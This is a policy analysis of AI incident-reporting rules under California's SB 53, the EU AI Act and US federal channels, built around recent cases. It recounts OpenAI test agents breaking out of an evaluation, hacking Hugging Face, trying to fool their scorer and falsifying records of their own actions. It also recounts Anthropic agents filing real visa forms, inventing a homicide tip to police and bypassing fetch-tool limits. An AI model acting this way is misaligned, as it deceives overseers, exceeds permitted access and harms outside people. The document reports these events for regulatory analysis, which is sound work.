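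METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked, although most accounts say they were looking for the answers to their test. Many of them had tasks that nobody could have completed, because the specified flaw could not be exploited, and they began looking for ways to fool the scorer. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the "flag", the piece of data that proves success. But they believed the scorer would also check the record of their work to see how they had obtained it. They broke into another company partly to get around this check, which METR believes OpenAI had never implemented.

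Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small. This finding matters for the California law.

OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine. It limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May, and it could redact non-public information. METR says the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted API credits worth roughly $400,000 to run its experiments. It also says that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of its judgements during drafting.

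Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, adds that the investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told the site that the investigators had done a good job but had not covered OpenAI's "organizational failures". His assessment seems fair, because METR's report is strong evidence of what the agents did, but the public has only OpenAI's own account of why staff let the test continue in June. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation, which could go further.

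### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It applies to "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have extra duties, such as publishing a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Frontier developers of any size must report incidents.

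Reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. An earlier version of the bill sent reports to the attorney general, according to a California Assembly analysis. The change probably makes developers a little more willing to write candidly, since Cal OES does not prosecute. The office also houses the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which already shares threat information with federal, local and private bodies. The centre hosts the reporting portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The law does not let Cal OES order a developer to do anything.

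Members of the public can also file reports, so Hugging Face could have used the portal as a victim. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. The form covers only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved a developer's internal use of a model.

Under California's reporting law, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. That authority need not be Cal OES, the state body that receives incident reports, so Cal OES may hear about the most urgent cases second-hand.

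The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass them to the governor, the Legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027, Cal OES must also give the governor and Legislature an annual summary that combines and anonymises the details.

Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The state should learn from these summaries about unreleased models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, but that depends on what the company decides to assess. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that if a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment,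 and the law sets no minimum for the assessment, a company has a reason to do it less thoroughly or skip it.

Only the attorney general can sue to enforce the law, and only large developers face penalties. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents but face no penalty under the act if they don't. Large developers can also be penalized for breaking their own published frameworks, so the attorney general might be able to investigate OpenAI on that basis whether or not the breach was reportable.

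### Testing the breach against the definition

The law defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four things:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law sets the scale at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
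3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

At the Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold". He was plainly right about the first three categories, because nobody died or was injured and there is no sign of damage anywhere near $1 billion. Lawmakers had narrowed some categories to events that actually cause harm, according to an analysis of late amendments published by the California Legislature. Without that change, the agents' escape might have been reportable as a loss of control.

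The deception criterion is harder to assess. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had simply used every means available to finish their tasks. METR's findings about falsified records, published a month later, make deception much easier to argue. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than a person, but OpenAI used both the scorer and the records to monitor the test.

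The law's exclusion covers tests "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking on assigned targets, so KQED probably overstates the exclusion when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena also think the breach arguably fell outside the exclusion.

The remaining requirement is that the incident materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to satisfy, because they see a breach with limited financial harm and no injuries as a long way from mass death. However, the law's definition of catastrophic risk mentions models that carry out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The Hugging Face agents did both, in an organised group of hundreds. An official could reasonably have decided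 that this showed a greater risk of something much worse, but people can disagree about what counts as "materially", and the developer makes the first judgement.

Snow's answer was defensible when he gave it, 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their reports. Cal OES continued to read the law narrowly afterwards. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require a report each time an AI company was involved in a cybersecurity incident.

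Even if the breach had qualified, the state might have learned little. The 15-day reporting period would have run from 20 July to 4 August, ending two weeks after OpenAI's public announcement. The required report could also have been shorter than the company's blog post.

### How low should the threshold be?

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that it was still a strong law but that the work was not finished. In September, he told Mission Local that he believed his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. That bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down.

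He may be right. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report safety incidents to the attorney general, and its definition of an incident included a model autonomously doing things no user had requested, which describes the Hugging Face attack well. But the incident also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection as it could under SB 53. The audits might have made more difference, because an auditor does not have to wait for a company to decide something is reportable.

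Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53 at all. Because the reporting threshold is so high, an absence of reports could mean that nothing serious has happened or that companies are not reporting, and Cal OES has no easy way to tell which.

Keeping the law narrow still has advantages. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues that SB 53 leaves room for experiment because it bases its rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. A broader reporting duty could also overwhelm Cal OES. AI companies are frequent targets of ordinary cyberattacks, and if they had to report each one, the office could easily miss important reports.

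Arnold and Llerena answer that a report as brief as California's takes so little work that the state can ask for many more of them and keep the narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures. They would require a report when an event is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. This is a sensible aim but a vague legal test, which is partly why they want regulators to have the power to fill in the details. They also suggest that the deadlines for reporting events like the Hugging Face breach could be fairly relaxed.

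The dates of the breach suggest otherwise. Suppose California had required a report whenever agents broke through the limits their developer had set. The deadline would have depended on which of OpenAI's observations counted as the discovery:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff had noticed | End of a 72-hour deadline | End of a 15-day deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Message board and forbidden internet access | 29 May | 10 June |
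| 27 June | Agents using the package service to move into the network | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July | Administrator-level compromise of that service | 8 July | 20 July |
| 20 July | Evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | 23 July | 4 August |

The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. If the clock had started on 27 June, a 72-hour deadline would have required a report 11 days before the break-in, while a 15-day deadline would have expired during it. An early report would have prevented the break-in only if someone at Cal OES had seen why it mattered and persuaded OpenAI to stop the tests, since the state could not order it to. OpenAI might also have argued that an on-call engineer's observation was not yet a "discovery" by the company.

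On 21 August, OpenAI called on California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against in 2025, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor models for potentially serious incidents during training and testing, and to better protect the whole development process against models that get around internal security.

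According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI defines those incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past an outside organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That would cover the Hugging Face breach, but perhaps not the warnings of 27 June and 5 July, when staff saw only a threat to OpenAI's own systems. Quiroz-Gutierrez also cites an expert who thinks the request could help OpenAI keep its lead, because smaller rivals would find the safeguards harder to afford. That suspicion is fair, but the safeguards may still be a good idea.

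### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with California's law and finds that all three address transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that New York allows 72 hours for reporting, while California's time limit depends on severity. But Arnold and Llerena point out that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. If a breach like the one at Hugging Face happened in 2027, it would therefore raise the same doubts in New York and Illinois as the original did in California, and New York's shorter deadline would make no difference if its law did not cover the event.

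New York has also placed oversight of its law in a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which is used to supervising and fining companies. California chose an emergency office and left penalties to the attorney general. New York's arrangement should make it easier to follow up on reports that lack detail, though companies may be more careful about what they admit.

A developer covered by all three laws will have to track each state's requirements for the same event. California lets Cal OES accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of its own reporting requirements, but this doesn't extend to other states' rules, so a report to New York would not satisfy the duty to report in California. In practice, developers will probably report to every state by the shortest deadline, because a company that has prepared a report for New York within three days has little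 reason to wait the 15 days California allows. California also requires regular summaries of internal risk assessments.

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor might find an incident that the developer had overlooked or decided not to report. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict the sharing of what officials learn about companies' internal use of models. They argue that if this information suggests a threat to national security, it is of little use "locked away in a state agency in Illinois", because the federal government will usually have to respond.

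### Trusting developers and checking them

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November, examines how to put SB 53 into practice. It describes the law as a bargain in which the state trusts companies, which have much of the relevant expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies then check the companies' claims. The study treats the law as a first step that should produce evidence for later policy. It lists the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years.

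OpenAI disclosed a great deal about the summer's events, including embarrassing facts, but the state had little means of checking its account. The state relied on OpenAI's report and on investigators whom the company had invited and whose questions it had limited. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

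That will take people who understand frontier models, and the state has to compete for them with the companies it oversees. For example, one of the study's 13 writers has since moved to Cal OES and another to Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group now works at OpenAI.

### The governor's order and a power to shut models down

Newsom responded to the incidents with an executive order in September. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, including the idea of a "kill switch". It convened experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws and to advise on how companies and the state could shut down a dangerous model before it did more harm. It also directed agencies to speed up work on two newly signed laws. One creates a framework for independent organisations that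 assess the safety of AI systems, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors.

The recommendations came out on 18 November in a report that the state's Government Operations Agency wrote after consulting the experts and Cal OES. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state set minimum standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of safety incident and have verified procedures for shutting down their models. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

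One proposal would give state officials an emergency power to order the immediate shutdown of AI systems they consider dangerous, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Cal OES had no such power in July and still doesn't, because the Legislature would have to pass a law to create it. Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation then, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

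A shutdown power would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face unless the state had learned of the earlier warnings. The attack was over by 13 July, and OpenAI did not know about it until a week later. The power might have been useful afterwards. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests on 20 July, but it did not report that the experimental model's whole family was shut down until 23 July, and it did not halt all training and use of the model until 25 July. On 29 July it found another version from the same family still running. An official with authority over the shutdown could have ordered all these steps on the first day and asked for proof that they had been carried out.

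Officials could use the power during an attack only if they heard about the attack within hours. The wider reporting duty in the November recommendations could help, but only if the Legislature also shortens the 15-day deadline.

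## European Union: OpenAI's incident report to the AI Office

OpenAI notified the European Commission, the EU's executive, that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a breach that fell below California's reporting threshold. It made the report under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, though lawyers still disagree about whether it had to. In July 2025, according to Wei and Heim, the EU and China were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports about general-purpose AI. The Commission has demanded information from OpenAI but, as of early December 2026, has not opened formal proceedings.

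### Two channels for reports

The AI Act treats models and systems separately. A model is the trained program, such as GPT-5.6 Sol. A system is something people can use for a purpose, such as software that ranks job applicants, and it may contain another company's model.

Article 55 of the Act covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of California's figure. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* requires the developer to report serious incidents and possible fixes "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The developer must also tell national authorities "as appropriate", which leaves much to its own judgement. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article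 55*, but the Commission could not enforce it until a year later.

Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure, and AI that serves as a safety part in products such as medical devices. The system's provider reports to the market surveillance authority (the national body that checks products for compliance) in the country where the incident happened. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 73*, that authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. It must also notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted. If the incident breached fundamental rights, the authority informs the public bodies that protect those rights. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reporting as a way to give authorities early warning of harmful patterns and make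 providers clearly accountable.

After reporting, the provider must investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. The rule is sensible for AI because a developer's first instinct is often to patch or retrain whatever went wrong. Article 55 has no equivalent, so a developer could retrain a misbehaving general-purpose model before the AI Office asked to see it.

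The same failure can be reported through both channels. If a hiring tool built on OpenAI's model went badly wrong, the tool's maker would report to a national authority and OpenAI might have to report to the AI Office. Both reports should then reach the Commission. A law of July 2026 simplified this a little for companies that make both the model and the product. It extended the AI Office's supervision to certain systems that these companies build on their own models and to AI inside very large online platforms, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Where the AI Office supervises a system, it also receives the Article 73 reports.

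### Definition and deadlines

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

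DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague, and that businesses have complained about this. The definition of "serious incident" also refers only to AI systems, although Article 55 uses the term for models.

A Code of Practice fills some of the gaps. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission, and companies may sign it and rely on it to demonstrate that they comply with Article 55. OpenAI signed in 2025. The Code adds a category that the Act's definition lacks, a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes cyberattacks and cases in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's control. The latest permitted dates for a first report are:

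| Result of the incident | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement (unlawful conduct that harms people in several member states) | 2 days | No separate category |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
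| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

For high-risk systems, the reporting period starts when the provider or, in some cases, the organisation using the system becomes aware of the serious incident. Under the Code, it starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The warning of 27 June came before the agents had attacked anyone, so the Code's reporting period would probably have started on 20 July, when OpenAI linked the agents to the Hugging Face incident.

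Both sets of rules discourage companies from waiting, as OpenAI did in Australia, until they know everything. Article 73 lets a provider send an incomplete report and finish it later. The Code calls for an update at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, then a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

The Code also gives some weight to near misses, which the Act does not mention. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds the term in three of the Code's measures. Companies must consider near misses when they identify risks, and a bad enough one can oblige them to reassess their whole safety framework, but they need not report it as an incident. The warnings at OpenAI in May and June fit this category well, so the Code arguably required the company to learn from them but not to disclose them.

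### When Article 73 takes effect

Sources disagree about whether the duty to report incidents with high-risk systems already applies. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives a starting date of 2 August 2026. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, tells firms that the duty applies from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

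The difference comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of July 2026, better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the main high-risk rules, but White & Case notes that the delay covers only Chapter III of the Act, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. The reporting duty therefore formally started in August 2026. But Chapter III also contains the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, the duty covers almost no systems, so Latvijas Banka's dates are the ones that apply in practice.

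If a hiring tool wrongly rejected thousands of women in the summer of 2027, its maker would therefore probably owe no report under Article 73. EU lawmakers attributed the delay to late preparation. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, published a text of the amending law that mentions slow work on technical standards, without which companies would struggle to comply. Article 73 also required the Commission to issue guidance on reporting by 2 August 2025, but the draft did not appear until that September. For now, the working channel for incident reports is the one OpenAI used to report to the AI Office.

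### What OpenAI reported, and what it did not

OpenAI seems to have told the Commission about the Hugging Face incident promptly. On 31 July a Commission official told reporters in Brussels that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told it privately about their incidents before these became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. (Anthropic's model Claude had gained access to three outside organisations during tests.) OpenAI went public on 21 July, so if the official was right, the Commission heard within about a day of OpenAI finding out. The same step took at least 29 days in Australia.

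Thomas Regnier, the Commission's digital spokesperson, confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI's formal report had arrived. He said such reports are "not just a tick-box", because a company must be precise about the measures it plans to take. Hennis notes that neither side has disclosed when OpenAI filed the report or under which provision. The Code's five-day deadline would have fallen on 25 July. Article 55 mainly requires promptness, but outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met that deadline.

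Hennis thought the report was about a different incident, in which OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki and used it as a message board. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published ten days later, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach and not the wiki takeover. Euractiv is probably right, since it had been asking the Commission directly about these reports.

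OpenAI also filed no report about its agents' activity on RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent security researchers revealed in September that the agents had targeted the registry in May. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI says that the agents used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case and was in touch with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

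Euractiv's inference that OpenAI reads "serious incident" fairly narrowly seems right. Such a reading is easy to defend for the wiki, where nobody was hurt and no important service stopped. It is harder to defend for RubyGems because, if the researchers are correct, agents attacked software infrastructure that many companies depend on, and the AI Office learned of it because outsiders investigated.

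The Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the Commission repeats this in its reporting template for general-purpose models, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This protects companies less than a safe harbour would, because the Commission can still use what it learns to investigate and fine them. It mainly reassures companies that they can report a doubtful case without admitting wrongdoing.

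### Requests for information, and talk of an investigation

Several outlets, including Euronews in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), have written that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. This is true in the everyday sense, since officials are asking what happened. The formal step so far is a request for information, which a company must answer but which does not accuse it of wrongdoing.

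When OpenAI first made contact, the Commission could only make non-binding requests, because its enforcement powers did not begin until 2 August. Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that Commission officials said on 31 July that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks.

The Commission sent the first binding requests in the last week of August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said they had gone to some developers of the most advanced models, but did not name them. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked how companies stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model once the public can use it. It also wrote to more than 30 companies about copyright.

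According to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), Virkkunen said in October that the recipients of the questions included OpenAI, Anthropic and several unnamed Chinese companies. She said the questions by then included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission had sent further questions by late November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises these as covering how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

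Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, cites a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily given the Commission documents, and that the AI Office sent its requests after judging those documents insufficient. Fischer and Presta describe this as the AI Office finding OpenAI's disclosure of the breach insufficient and opening an investigation. However, the finding seems to have been about the voluntary documents as a whole, and the AI Office has not announced a verdict on the incident report.

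On 4 December, 136 days after OpenAI announced the breach, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Unlike Cal OES, the AI Office has substantial enforcement powers. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine it for not responding. It can also evaluate the model itself and ask the company to take specific measures. For breaking the Act's rules, it can impose a fine of 3% of annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Even €15 million is more than 15 times California's maximum penalty for a violation.

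The timing may limit any fine, because the breach happened in July, before the penalty rules applied. OpenAI could argue that the Commission cannot punish it for what it did or failed to do then. That argument would be weaker for a failure that continued into August, such as leaving the RubyGems incident unreported or keeping poor safeguards in place.

Some campaigners want the Commission to go further. Uuk describes an open letter from three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. It urges EU leaders to support the full range of steps, up to fines and removing models from the market. The signatories also want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims, because its most demanding rules rely on what developers declare about themselves. A request for information has the same weakness, because the AI Office can compel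 an answer but cannot easily tell whether it is complete. GovAI adds that the EU's rules do not require an independent outside investigation after an incident.

### Does a breach without casualties count?

Nobody died in the Hugging Face breach and no critical infrastructure failed, so on a strict reading of the Act's four categories, the best arguments for a duty to report involve property and fundamental rights. The agents stole credentials and private code, but it is unclear whether this was "serious" harm to property. The theft of Europeans' personal data might qualify, since EU privacy law protects a fundamental right, but the published accounts concern credentials and code more than personal records.

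The Commission interprets the term more broadly. Fischer and Presta note that its guidelines on general-purpose models count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, though the guidelines are not binding and the EU's courts could reject them. Fischer and Presta conclude that it remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report, and they link to an article on the legal site Lawfare that argues the Act's definition does not cover the attack.

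Unlike Fischer and Presta, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. The two positions are compatible if Fischer and Presta mean the definition alone, without the guidelines and the Code.

In practice, OpenAI would find it hard to reject the broader reading. It signed a Code that lists cyberattacks among serious incidents and sets a deadline for reporting them, and it relies on that Code to show that it complies with the law. The Commission, which would bring any case, reads the Act the same way. A developer that had not signed could more easily dispute that reading, and might win in court. The Commission could reduce the doubt by asking lawmakers to add serious cybersecurity breaches to the definition of a serious incident. This would be a small change,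 and companies that follow the Code should already be prepared for it.

### Does the Act reach a model in testing?

The other dispute is about whether the AI Act covers the model. An unreleased OpenAI model did most of the hacking during an internal test, and the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model is put on the market. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, notes in *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* that this limit appears in both the Act's scope and its definition of a general-purpose model. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, therefore thinks the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules. He sees this as a structural gap, because developers run their most demanding tests of a model's abilities before they release it.

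There are at least four replies to Küsters.

- **A released model took part.** The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, from a trade group for small technology firms, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale in Europe and that its developer had a duty to report serious incidents. OpenAI could answer that it was testing a version of Sol without the usual filters, but the Act's obligations attach to the model, and a test of a released model is not a test before release.
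- **The agents left the test.** The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed environment and affects real systems. The Act's definition of real-world testing describes trials that a company sets up on purpose, so an accidental escape fits it poorly.
- **Internal use can count as release.** The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model may count as being on the market if its developer uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service, or if that use affects people's rights in the EU. This would matter if OpenAI's staff also used the unreleased model to build products. Testing alone would probably not be enough.
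- **The risk rules mention development.** Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the "development" of a model as well as its sale and use.

The strongest of these replies is that Sol was involved, which probably makes the Hugging Face breach reportable if one accepts the Commission's view of cybersecurity incidents. But Sol's presence in the test was a coincidence. If the test had used only the unreleased model, the attack could have been just as bad, and OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not reporting it.

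The Commission could also act under the wording on development. Stanciuc reports, citing Bloomberg's sources, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then not have to prove that OpenAI owed it a report, but it would still have to explain how the duty can apply to development when the Act exempts development before release. A plausible answer is that a company with powerful models already on the market must manage the risks of developing their successors, but no court has ruled on this.

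Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains a separate exemption for models that a company builds and puts into service purely for scientific research. OpenAI would struggle to use it for Sol, which is a commercial product. Its claim for the experimental model would be stronger but still doubtful, because a company that sells AI usually intends its research to improve its products.

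Küsters proposes that the Commission clarify how companies should report incidents that occur in testing before release, through the Code, new guidance or a dedicated mechanism. Guidance would be quick, but it could not override an exemption in the Act, so a developer could resist it until lawmakers changed the text. MLex reports that lawmakers and legal experts have begun to debate whether the Act needs such a change.

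### One event, several authorities

The EU's rules become harder to follow when an AI agent harms someone inside the EU, because the victim may also have to report. Suppose an agent broke into a hospital in a member state, disrupted its booking system and copied patients' records. At least three laws could apply:

| Law | Who reports | Who receives the report | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | The model's developer | The AI Office | Without undue delay; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code |
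| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | The hospital | The national cyber authority or response team | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice |
| GDPR, the EU's privacy regulation | The hospital | The national data protection authority | 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk |

The hospital's reports should arrive within three days of its discovering the attack, but the hospital may not know that the intruder was an AI agent, and the developer's report may come weeks later. NIS2 requires cyber authorities to alert data protection authorities when they see a likely breach of personal data. It dates from 2022, before the AI Office existed, so it doesn't require them to alert the AI Office too. Somebody would have to notice that the hospital's reports to national authorities and the developer's later report to the AI Office described the same attack.

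The AI Act includes rules to limit duplicate reports about high-risk systems. If the provider of a stand-alone system already has an equivalent duty to report under another EU law, Article 73 requires it to report only breaches of fundamental-rights law. A similar rule applies to medical devices. This saves companies work, but it means that the authorities watching for patterns in AI failures may not hear about a death involving a diagnostic system unless the medical regulator tells them.

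Article 73 also depends on every country having an authority ready to receive reports. Member states had to name theirs by 2 August 2025, and many, including Germany, missed the deadline. The delay to the high-risk rules has made this less urgent, but it still matters for Article 55, because a developer that wants to warn the country where its agent did the damage needs to know which authority to contact.

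The Commission proposed a partial solution in November 2025, as part of a package of changes to digital law. Companies would report an incident once, through a single entry point run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA would pass the information to each authority entitled to it, and the authorities would keep their separate powers. In the hospital's case, one form could satisfy both NIS2 and the GDPR, and the cyber and privacy authorities would see the same facts at about the same time.

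The proposal covers those two laws, DORA's rules for financial firms, and two others. Serious incidents under the AI Act would still be reported through their own channels, so the proposal could spare the hospital some paperwork without connecting its report to the developer's. Adding the AI Act would help, particularly if the form included a question about whether an AI agent might have been involved and reports answering yes were copied to the AI Office. But a single entry point would attract hackers, since it would hold details of weaknesses across Europe.

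None of this is in force. After the AI changes took effect in July 2026, White & Case reported that the Parliament and Council were still negotiating the rest of the package, including the amendments to NIS2 and the GDPR. The EU had fast-tracked the part that postponed obligations because it had to pass before the original deadline of 2 August.

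## United States: Anthropic's agents on government websites and the federal reporting channel

The US federal government has no counterpart to the EU's AI Office, and no federal law clearly requires developers to report AI incidents. In October 2026, federal officials began planning a channel for such reports. That same month, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that its agents had filed visa applications with the State Department and sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

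Neither incident did much damage. In both, an agent used a public web form much as any visitor could, so the government's cyber defences had no intrusion to detect. Officials learned that an AI system was responsible because Anthropic told them.

### What the agents did

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour:

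- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to get past limits on the tool that fetches web pages.

The visa applications came from tests that were supposed to use practice environments. When the practice environments failed to load, the agents submitted 20 incomplete applications on the State Department's live site (Cross, *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, 2026). *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they filed one in May and 19 in August, all for nonimmigrant visas, which are for tourists, students and other temporary visitors. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News,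 adds that the model should have stopped before submitting forms on a government site.

The Philadelphia incident involved a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had told it to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it landed on a police page that described an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of the killer.

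Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the company acknowledged that these instructions "did not rule out form submissions". This was a gap, but most people would understand a ban on destructive submissions to cover false evidence in a murder case.

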